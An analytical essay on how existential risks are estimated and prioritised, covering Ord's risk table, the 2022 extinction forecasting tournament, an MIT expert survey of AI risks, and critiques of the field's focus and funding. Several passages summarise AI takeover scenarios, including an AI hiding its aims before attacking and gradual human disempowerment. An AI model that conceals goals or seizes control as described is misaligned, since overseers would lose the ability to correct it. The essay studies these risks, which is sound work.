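0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

A critic can see which step to dispute, but small disagreements about the steps compound. Raising each step's probability by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100 percent, gives about 13 percent, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6 percent. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent.

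Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to Beard, Rowe and Fox in the same journal. He found that the easier a method was to use, the poorer its results tended to be, so better numbers generally cost more work. He also stressed that a nuclear war is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers from it, so an analyst needs two estimates:

P(existential catastrophe from nuclear war) = P(nuclear war) × P(no recovery, given a nuclear war)

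Past crises and false alarms offer some evidence about the first probability. There is hardly any about the second.

### Ord's table

The best-known ranking in the existential risk community comes from *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute. Ord estimated the chance that each source of risk would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

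| Source | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
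| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exploding star | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All sources | 1 in 6 |

He reached these figures by very different methods. He based the asteroid figure on the counts of craters and orbits that NASA's advisers used. He estimated natural risk as a whole from how long humans and similar species have lasted. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had carried a 1 percent chance of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. At 1 in 10,000 per century, it would have been about 82 percent.

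No such record exists for AI. Ord started from the view, common among AI researchers, that there was about an even chance of AI surpassing people in the coming century. Drawing on years of reading and argument, he then made his own judgment that if this happened, humanity would have about a one in five chance of losing control of its future. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about one in ten.

Ord warned that his figures could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. An error of that size in his figure for either AI or engineered pandemics could make the two risks equal. It would not change the order of AI and asteroids, because his table makes AI 100,000 times more likely to end humanity's prospects. The table therefore gives a donor good reason to put AI and engineered pandemics above asteroids, but only a weak reason to put AI above pandemics.

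### A tournament about extinction

Ord's table gave one person's estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked 169 people the same sort of question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the next year or two. Some of the superforecasters had earned the title in the US intelligence tournament where Mellers and colleagues tested their training courses.

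The tournament ran from June to October and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined a team made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next they worked in mixed teams, and finally they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants had 59 questions to choose from and typically spent dozens of hours on them, and it treats the results as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes.

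Paying forecasters for accuracy is difficult when a question will not be settled until 2100, and impossible if everyone has died by then. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Philip Tetlock and two co-authors, 2022) proposed reciprocal scoring as a way round this. Forecasters give their own probability and also predict what other careful forecasters will say, and the organisers reward the second prediction. The idea is that people who cannot see the others' answers will do best by working out what the evidence supports. In a randomised experiment on other questions, this produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did. But if most participants share a mistake, the method rewards those who predict it. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030 and also gave prizes for persuasive arguments.

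The table shows median estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100. The organisers defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The expert figure for each cause comes only from specialists in that danger.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Disease, natural or engineered | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

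Both groups ranked AI first, as Ord had, but disagreed about second place. The experts' figure for disease comes from only seven people who completed a final questionnaire. Bridget Williams, who worked on the tournament's biological questions, reports that experts as a single group ranked disease below both AI and nuclear war.

The order also depends on how bad an event has to be before it counts. The organisers separately asked about a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave nuclear war a 4 percent chance of causing one by 2100, AI 2.13 percent and disease about 1.8 percent. So the same people ranked nuclear war first as a global catastrophic risk and AI first as a cause of extinction. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave far more than 5,000 alive.

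The two groups were much closer when they had a historical base rate. Several teams calculated from past epidemics that a disease had roughly a 20 to 24 percent chance of killing 1 percent of humanity by 2100. Both groups then lowered this to allow for modern medicine, the experts to 8 percent and the superforecasters to 4 percent.

### Four months without agreement

Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. At the end, the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, so part of the gap probably came from general pessimism or optimism, which arguments about AI would not have changed.

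Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when events could not soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

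The format may be partly to blame. Some participants complained that their teams, made up of about a dozen mostly anonymous people, communicated slowly in writing, and that a reply could take more than a week. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament, and found that many of his colleagues thought recent progress was hype. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Forty-two percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts were not a random sample of their professions.

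Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.088 percent, and among the five experts in the top fifth of their group it was 0.24 percent. This may not be a good reason to trust the lower numbers, because superforecasters outscored experts only by better predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with one another for years.

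In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander, who later rewrote drafts of AI 2027, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33 percent to between 20 and 25 percent after seeing the tournament's results. He admitted that no result from the tournament could justify an estimate above about 5 or 10 percent, but he stayed above that because he found the sceptics' reported arguments weak.

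In a smaller, narrower study, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. The institute reports that the worried participants gave AI a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12 percent. Neither side changed its estimate much. They expected one of their best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

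### A gold medal in 2025

By September 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known. The worst surprises concerned AI. In 2022, superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. It did so that July. AI systems also did much better than expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

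The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to everything else. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a rule that continued existing trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, which is a good reason to prefer a group's estimate to one person's.

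Participants who did well on the 38 short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who did badly. The institute therefore could not use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, as it had hoped to do.

The superforecasters underestimated AI, but their other answers suggest that raising their extinction estimate to correct for this would close only part of the gap with the experts. After the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, still below the 2 percent that experts had given without that assumption. The two groups therefore also disagreed about what would happen once somebody built AGI. The next batch of answers is due in 2030.

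In later studies, the institute asked more directly about things that people could change. In 2025, biosecurity experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. They put it at 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected that to happen after 2030, but tests showed that a model had already done it in April 2025. The 0.3 percent estimate was therefore out of date almost as soon as they gave it, although a reader who knew about the tests could use the 1.5 percent estimate instead.

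*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Forecasting Research Institute 2024) reports forecasts from a study conducted with the Open Nuclear Network. Experts gave a 5 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045, superforecasters about 1 percent and the public 10 percent. Experts thought that regular reviews of safeguards against accidental launches would cut this risk by a fifth, while superforecasters thought they would cut it by a tenth. The reviews would therefore lower the risk by 1 percentage point on the experts' figures (5% × 0.2) and by about 0.1 points on the superforecasters' (1% × 0.1). In expectation, they would save at least 100,000 lives on the experts' figures and at least 10,000 on the superforecasters'.

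### 272 experts and 24 dangers from AI

Comparing estimates from different studies is risky because the same word can mean very different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that the research group MIT FutureTech ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants rated 24 kinds of risk from AI, each judging the severity of only those they knew about. Participants gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no extra precautions.

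In this study, however, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005. An AI-driven market crash that killed nobody could count as a catastrophe, although it would be far from an existential risk. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people.

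AI experts in the tournament gave a 0.35 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The MIT participants gave 21.5 percent, roughly sixty times as much, to a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone. Some of that difference may reflect three years of rapid progress, but nobody can tell how much, because the two groups were estimating such different things. Someone who missed this could easily conclude that experts had become far more frightened.

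The study also shows how hard it is to rank risks that experts rate similarly. These are the five they considered most severe.

| Risk from AI | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
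| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The severity scores are almost identical, and most of the confidence intervals overlap heavily. A funder could reasonably conclude that these risks worried the participants more than others on the list, but not that the risk from weapons deserves more money than the risk from concentration of power.

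The rows also can't be added together, because some risks overlap. An attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9^18), but Saeri and colleagues warn against that inference because the catastrophes are probably related. Splitting AI risk into 24 parts may also have raised the estimates through the unpacking effect. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

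The participants thought sensible precautions would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 12 percent for dangerous capabilities and from about 17 to 7 percent for competition. Environmental damage would then tie with dangerous capabilities and weapons at 12 percent. The ranking of AI's dangers therefore depends on how one expects governments to respond. The study did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost.

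### Which kind of AI catastrophe?

Experts have even more trouble ranking particular stories. In a 2021 survey, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided 100 percent of the probability among five scenarios and "other". In one scenario, a single AI became superintelligent and seized control, much as in Bostrom's book. In another, many AI systems gradually gained influence and then turned on people. In a third, AI systems pursued easily measured goals until people had lost control of the future. The remaining two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI made worse.

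The median probabilities for the five stories ranged only from 10 to 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. The five medians were close because researchers' strong opinions differed and roughly cancelled out, not because most researchers considered the stories equally likely. For every story, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, and 77 percent of respondents gave at least one story 5 percent or less. Respondents also reported little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

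A donor could not have used this survey to choose between research on sudden takeovers and research on gradual ones. It did suggest that the field had focused too much on a few famous stories, since the researchers surveyed thought "other" more likely than any of them. Some described those other possibilities in their comments. Most of these had no published account, and researchers had explored the rest in less detail than the five in the survey.

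### Forecasts from 1988

Very few people have checked forecasts that looked decades ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change.

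Nuclear specialists beat both the other forecasters and a rule that used the true base rate, which nobody could have known at the time. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better, they averaged 0.034 against 0.057 for non-specialists. Specialists in border disputes did no better than non-specialists, averaging 0.097 against 0.092. Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but about two and a half times as fast for borders.

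This gives some support to the idea that experts can see 25 years ahead on some subjects, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction. Tetlock's team chose events that were neither very rare nor very common, and the forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. They rounded most small chances down, so 65 percent of their answers were zero. On that scale, an expert who gave AI extinction a 3 percent chance and a superforecaster who gave it 0.38 percent would both have written zero.

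People may also be unable to express such small chances reliably. In a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. Staff at the institute expected a smaller effect among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but had not tested this at the time.

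### Too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or with a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. For AI extinction, they wrote, there are no comparable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, which looks more rigorous than it is when stated as a number. They also argued that governments owe citizens a justification for restricting what they may do, and that one group's intuition is not enough.

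Scott Alexander had defended such probabilities a few months earlier. He pointed out that good forecasters regularly put numbers on events that have never happened before, and that their numbers are well calibrated. Things they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time, so they must be doing more than guessing.

He is right about ordinary one-off events, such as whether a particular government will fall. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this record is almost no evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities, because scoring rules barely penalize errors there. On the 0-to-1 Brier score, saying f when the true chance is p adds (f − p)² to the average penalty. Saying 70 percent when the truth is 60 percent adds 0.01. Saying 1 percent when the truth is 0.1 percent exaggerates the danger tenfold but adds only 0.000081, less than a hundredth as much. A forecaster could make that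 second error repeatedly and still have an excellent record.

Critics of Tetlock's earlier work make a related objection in *The Probability Conflation* (2023). Drawing partly on experience in insurance, they say that decision-makers are usually poor at using probabilities, and ask whether moving an estimate from 15 to 17 percent has ever changed a practical decision. Such a small change probably seldom has, but the dispute over AI extinction is about whether the chance is 0.38 percent, 3 percent or 10 percent. Differences this large could affect whether a government considers halting a technology.

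The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that refusing to state a probability does not remove the need for one. A government that spends nothing on a danger is behaving as if the danger were small. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they favour policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk is high or low, such as better defences against cyberattacks. Baum had similarly argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability of an existential catastrophe. Supporters of a measure that is cheap or useful for other reasons can make their case without one. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much harder to answer for costly measures that make sense only if the risk is high.

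### The stories behind the numbers

Probability estimates also depend on scenarios, because forecasters have to imagine how an event would happen before they can say how likely it is. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, teams who argued that AI could cause extinction wrote about engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, tiny robots and attacks on supply chains. Sceptics imagined people surviving in remote places because no AI would bother to kill them. The teams' percentages summarise these scenarios, and a team that had imagined different ones might have reached a different figure.

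The organisers left extinction by disease out of the main tournament because their funders feared that participants who discussed how a pathogen could kill everyone might come up with dangerous ideas. Participants instead estimated the probability of extinction by disease in separate questionnaires, without discussing or explaining their answers, so these estimates received the least scrutiny of any in the ranking.

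The two groups also gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons, even though experts thought extinction by disease about 80 times as likely as superforecasters did. Williams suggests that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen, or that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimate with the routes to extinction.

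### From probabilities to money

The tournament's participants did not always give the most money to the catastrophe they thought most likely. When the institute asked how they would spend an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. The institute then asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI.

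Hadshar suggests that the forecasters considered AI underfunded, so that a little more money would do more good there, even if nuclear war deserved more in total. They made those choices in 2022 and early 2023, and funding for AI safety has since grown several times over. The same forecasters could therefore now give the next $10,000 to something else without changing any of their probabilities.

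## Do vivid stories draw attention away from other risks?

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament wanted AI to get the largest share of a small extra sum. Money and researchers' time that go to AI cannot go to other dangers, and critics think stories of AI takeover have attracted too much of both. They say sudden disasters with an obvious culprit may crowd out slow ones, or ones that combine several failures. They also say that talk of extinction may distract people from harm that AI already does, and that a small, unusual group may be choosing the futures that everyone else prepares for. Only the complaint about distraction has had a proper experimental test, which measured people's worries and found little sign of it. Nobody has run a comparable test on budgets.

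### Losing control slowly

In most takeover stories an AI hides its aims and then attacks, as Agent-4 and its successor do in AI 2027. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without any AI plotting to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that none of these systems can run without human workers. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, people would lose their wages, then their influence as customers, and they could no longer put pressure on anyone by striking.

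A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. It could share those profits, but people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Any company or country that kept people in charge would risk losing to rivals that did not. People might end up unable to afford land, energy or food even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

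Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this. They would start by measuring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect these measures to delay the problem at best, because companies will try harder to evade a rule the more profit it costs them.

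According to Kulveit and colleagues, sudden takeover and deliberate misuse have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. If so, much of that work would not help here. For example, a test that detects deception is no use against a process in which all the models are honest.

It is less clear that researchers overlooked the slow version because it lacked a good story. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that evolutionary pressures might slowly erode humanity's potential, and Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in 2019. In the 2021 survey, AI safety and governance researchers gave two stories about a gradual loss of control roughly as much probability as the one in which a single AI seizes power, so they had plainly heard of the danger. If their estimates were right, gradual routes deserved about as much work as sudden ones, so Kulveit and colleagues have a reasonable case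 that the field neglected them.

The 2025 paper gave the idea a memorable name and a much fuller threat model, and other researchers soon took it up. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of gradual disempowerment that starts with AI replacing workers and ends with people unable to pay for basic needs. By August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) had described gradual accounts as "a new class" of scenario and criticised two of them in detail.

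A slow risk can therefore gain researchers' attention once someone explains how it would happen, as this paper did without characters, dates or a villain. The paper's timing may also have helped, since AI systems took on much more paid work in the months after it appeared. There is no good evidence yet that it affected funding.

### Several disasters at once

Toby Ord's table gives each danger its own row, and researchers also typically study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk acknowledges this in *Global systemic risk* and says it is trying to change the practice.

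Studying disasters separately can hide a large part of the risk. As an invented example, suppose humanity could recover from a nuclear war or an engineered plague, but not from both within a few years, and each has a 10 percent chance of happening over some period. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1 percent. But a war might wreck the laboratories that keep dangerous viruses contained and raise the chance of a plague to 50 percent, which would make the chance of both 5 percent (0.1 × 0.5). A team that considered each disaster alone would find that humanity could recover from either one and put the total risk at zero.

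*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, tries to quantify such combinations. It uses five stories set between 2025 and 2075: a climate cataclysm, a world war, runaway AI, an escape of synthetic organisms, and a long boom that ends in collapse. The study translates each story into changes in 19 indicators, such as GDP growth and trade, and then combines them. In the model, the world recovers within 25 years from any single catastrophe, but not from several that strike close together around the middle of the period. When a modest penalty is added for each interaction, three to five catastrophes at once put humanity on a path towards extinction.

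The study is weak evidence about extinction because its model includes no deaths and its most important result depends on an assumed interaction penalty. Its shocks are also mild. The most severe category changes a growth rate by 50 percent, and in most cases the shocks slow growth without reversing it. An economy whose growth fell from 3 percent a year to 1.5 percent would still be 45 percent larger after 25 years. The study is more useful for showing that scenarios can cover combined disasters and be as interesting as a story about a single disaster.

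Vivid stories are probably not the main reason researchers study these dangers separately. Virologists and climate scientists train in different departments, publish in different journals and apply to different funders, and they would do so even if nobody had ever written about an AI takeover.

### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, points out that by then the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, report that critics fear the debate uses up "intellectual, regulatory and material resources" they would rather devote to problems such as the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police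 vulnerable groups. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books like Bostrom's contain wonderful stories that make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't show where the greatest risk lies.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about AI catastrophe make people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each group read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, either AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ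 in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also thought AI was slightly more capable of causing these harms. All groups thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

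In the second experiment, however, the catastrophe headlines lowered the expected impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment showed no such drop, so the earlier one may have been due to chance.

Readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the experiments support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treats them as proof that the distraction claim is false. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The post is probably right that worries often reinforce each other, since someone who distrusts AI companies because of one danger may support inspecting them for others.

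But the experiment measured concern, which people don't have to divide between risks as they do money. A participant can rate both extinction and bias eight out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million cannot give $8 million to each. The headlines in the experiment also didn't compete for space. In a newspaper, distraction would most likely happen when an editor ran an article about extinction in place of one about biased algorithms. The participants were members of the public who answered soon after reading five headlines, and few of them decide what a ministry or a large donor funds. To learn about the effect on budgets, researchers would have to follow particular funders over several years and find out what each would otherwise have supported.

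The evidence from legislation does not suggest much crowding out either. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill on catastrophic harms from AI that would have required safety tests and made large companies liable, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The European Union did pass its AI Act, which *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes as aimed at present harms and informed by critics of the extinction debate. Two cases are a very small sample, and the California bill still took up legislators' time.

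Extinction stories may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on these stories have not produced sustained mobilisation. In a test with 1,063 people, they found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. If extinction stories do divert resources from present harms, they more likely do so by persuading a few donors and officials than by persuading the public.

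### Who chooses the futures?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at two of the field's leading institutes, in Oxford and Cambridge, when they wrote its best-known internal critique, *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that the most influential work on existential risk rests on three uncommon beliefs, which are transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, so creating happy people counts as much as helping those who already exist. Strong longtermism is the view that we should often choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

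These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe covered any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", meaning about as much control over nature as is physically possible. That definition puts a billion years of peaceful, equal and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

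Cremer and Kemp (2024) connect this to storytelling in a version of the paper published as a book chapter. When researchers ask which single hazard could kill everyone, they favour hazards for which "a seemingly more complete story can be told". Decades of measurements limit claims about climate change, but nobody can yet rule out most of the ways an AI might kill people. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much any process adds to the overall chance of extinction, including by leaving societies less able to cope with the next shock.

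This is a fair criticism of how some researchers separate existential risks from others. It is less convincing as an explanation of where the money went, because Holden Karnofsky knew the takeover story for years before he funded work on it. A shortage of data also doesn't make a danger small, since estimates made with little data can be much too low as well as much too high.

Cremer and Kemp also worry that remedies can do harm. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers they later kept, and the threat of nuclear war gave one person, the American president, the power to order a nuclear attack. Bostrom has discussed a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones so that the authorities could stop someone from building a civilisation-ending weapon, but people who find that future more frightening than the weapon had no say in the discussion.

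They propose that researchers study how humanity could die out separately from the ethics of what kind of future is worth having, and that they state their moral and factual assumptions openly. They also suggest borrowing methods from climate science and disaster research, which look at who is exposed to a hazard and how vulnerable they are, as well as at the hazard itself. They want the field to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and put its policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would discuss them before deciding.

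An assembly would be a good way to decide which risks are worth taking, because citizens who would live under constant surveillance are entitled to weigh it against a small chance of disaster. It is less clear that they could settle how large that chance is. A more varied group may well make better estimates, but citizens would still rely on experts to describe the dangers, and whoever picked the experts and scenarios would have a great deal of influence. Assemblies might not draw more attention to slow or combined risks either, since the public is at least as likely as researchers to find a sudden disaster easier to picture.

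The field has moved some way towards its critics. Ord treats some lesser catastrophes as "risk factors" that make an existential catastrophe more likely, though Cremer and Kemp think the distinction between risk factors and direct risks is itself speculative. Their complaint that researchers rarely consider stopping a dangerous technology is now out of date, at least for AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the group that wrote AI 2027 has since published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040.

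Oldenburg and Papyshev worry about narrowness on all sides of the AI debate. They compare three sociotechnical imaginaries of AI through one text each: a problem statement by MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms AI already causes. MIRI fears extinction and wants an international halt or strict controls, Andreessen wants growth unhindered by regulators, and DAIR wants marginalised communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat the path of technology as fixed, and so leave policymakers with only extreme options.

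Oldenburg and Papyshev's own examples do not fit this claim well. MIRI asks governments to stop AI, so it presumably thinks AI can be stopped, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves note that DAIR regards AI as something people can reshape or reject. The three manifestos are good evidence of how differently people picture AI's future, but they reveal little about what officials do and do not show that any of these pictures led a government to stop considering an option.

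### What researchers write about

Vivid stories don't seem to decide what researchers study. Many people watched *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, yet nuclear war did not form a group of its own when *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) mapped the field.

Researchers collected 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and used software to group those that cite the same sources. After they removed irrelevant groups, such as papers on the risks of an illness to one patient, ten groups remained. AI had the most publications, with climate change a close second. Other groups covered pandemics, biotechnology, governance, and food security after a catastrophe. The number of documents published each year grew from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

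Climate change ranks second by number of papers even though it is slow and has no single culprit, which is evidence against the idea that only sudden disasters get noticed. However, donors' grants are far more concentrated on AI than these papers are, and a count of papers cannot show which danger researchers consider most urgent.

The search also missed most climate research and most writing on nuclear war, which scholars have studied since the 1940s, because most of that work uses neither phrase. Jehn and colleagues therefore describe what people in and around this field write, not how much the world knows about each danger. They searched in July 2024, before the recent surge in AI funding. Several of them work in the field, and Kemp is a co-author, though their data and code are public.

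Their figures support Cremer and Kemp's account of who does the research. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60 percent of the publications, and about three-quarters of the authors were men, including all ten of the most prolific. Because these groups have written most of the research, nobody has tested whether a different group would have chosen other topics.

The review also contains the best sign that one danger can draw researchers away from others. In 2020, publications on pandemics rose while those in every other group fell or stayed level. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers switched to COVID-19. Lockdowns may explain part of the fall, but publications across science as a whole did not dip that year. However, the cause was a real pandemic, which gives researchers a much stronger reason to change topics than any scenario does.

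### Neglected by what standard?

Defenders of the field can reply that greater dangers should get more attention. Few people object that asteroids get less money than AI, because a catastrophic impact is so unlikely. To show that a danger is neglected, a critic has to say how much attention it should get.

One simple way to divide money between risks is to assume that each doubling of spending on any risk removes the same fraction of it. The best split is then proportional to the probabilities, so a risk that is three times as likely should get three times the money. AI should get about three times as much as disease by the 2022 experts' median estimates of extinction risk, and about 32 times as much by the superforecasters' estimates. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed between five and six times as much to AI as to biosecurity, which is too much by the experts' estimates and far too little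 by the superforecasters'.

By either group's estimates, nuclear war deserves nearly a fifth as much funding as AI, but Coefficient Giving listed no programme for it that year. The case that this donor neglects nuclear war is therefore stronger than the case that it neglects disease. It is not conclusive, because governments also spend money on preventing nuclear war and a foundation may have little influence over nuclear weapons. The forecasters' probabilities also depend partly on which stories they have read.

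In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a different claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that the most neglected defence against AI risks is societal resilience, roughly the ability of institutions to withstand a shock and recover from it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that the slower adaptation of people and organisations will set the pace of its effects.

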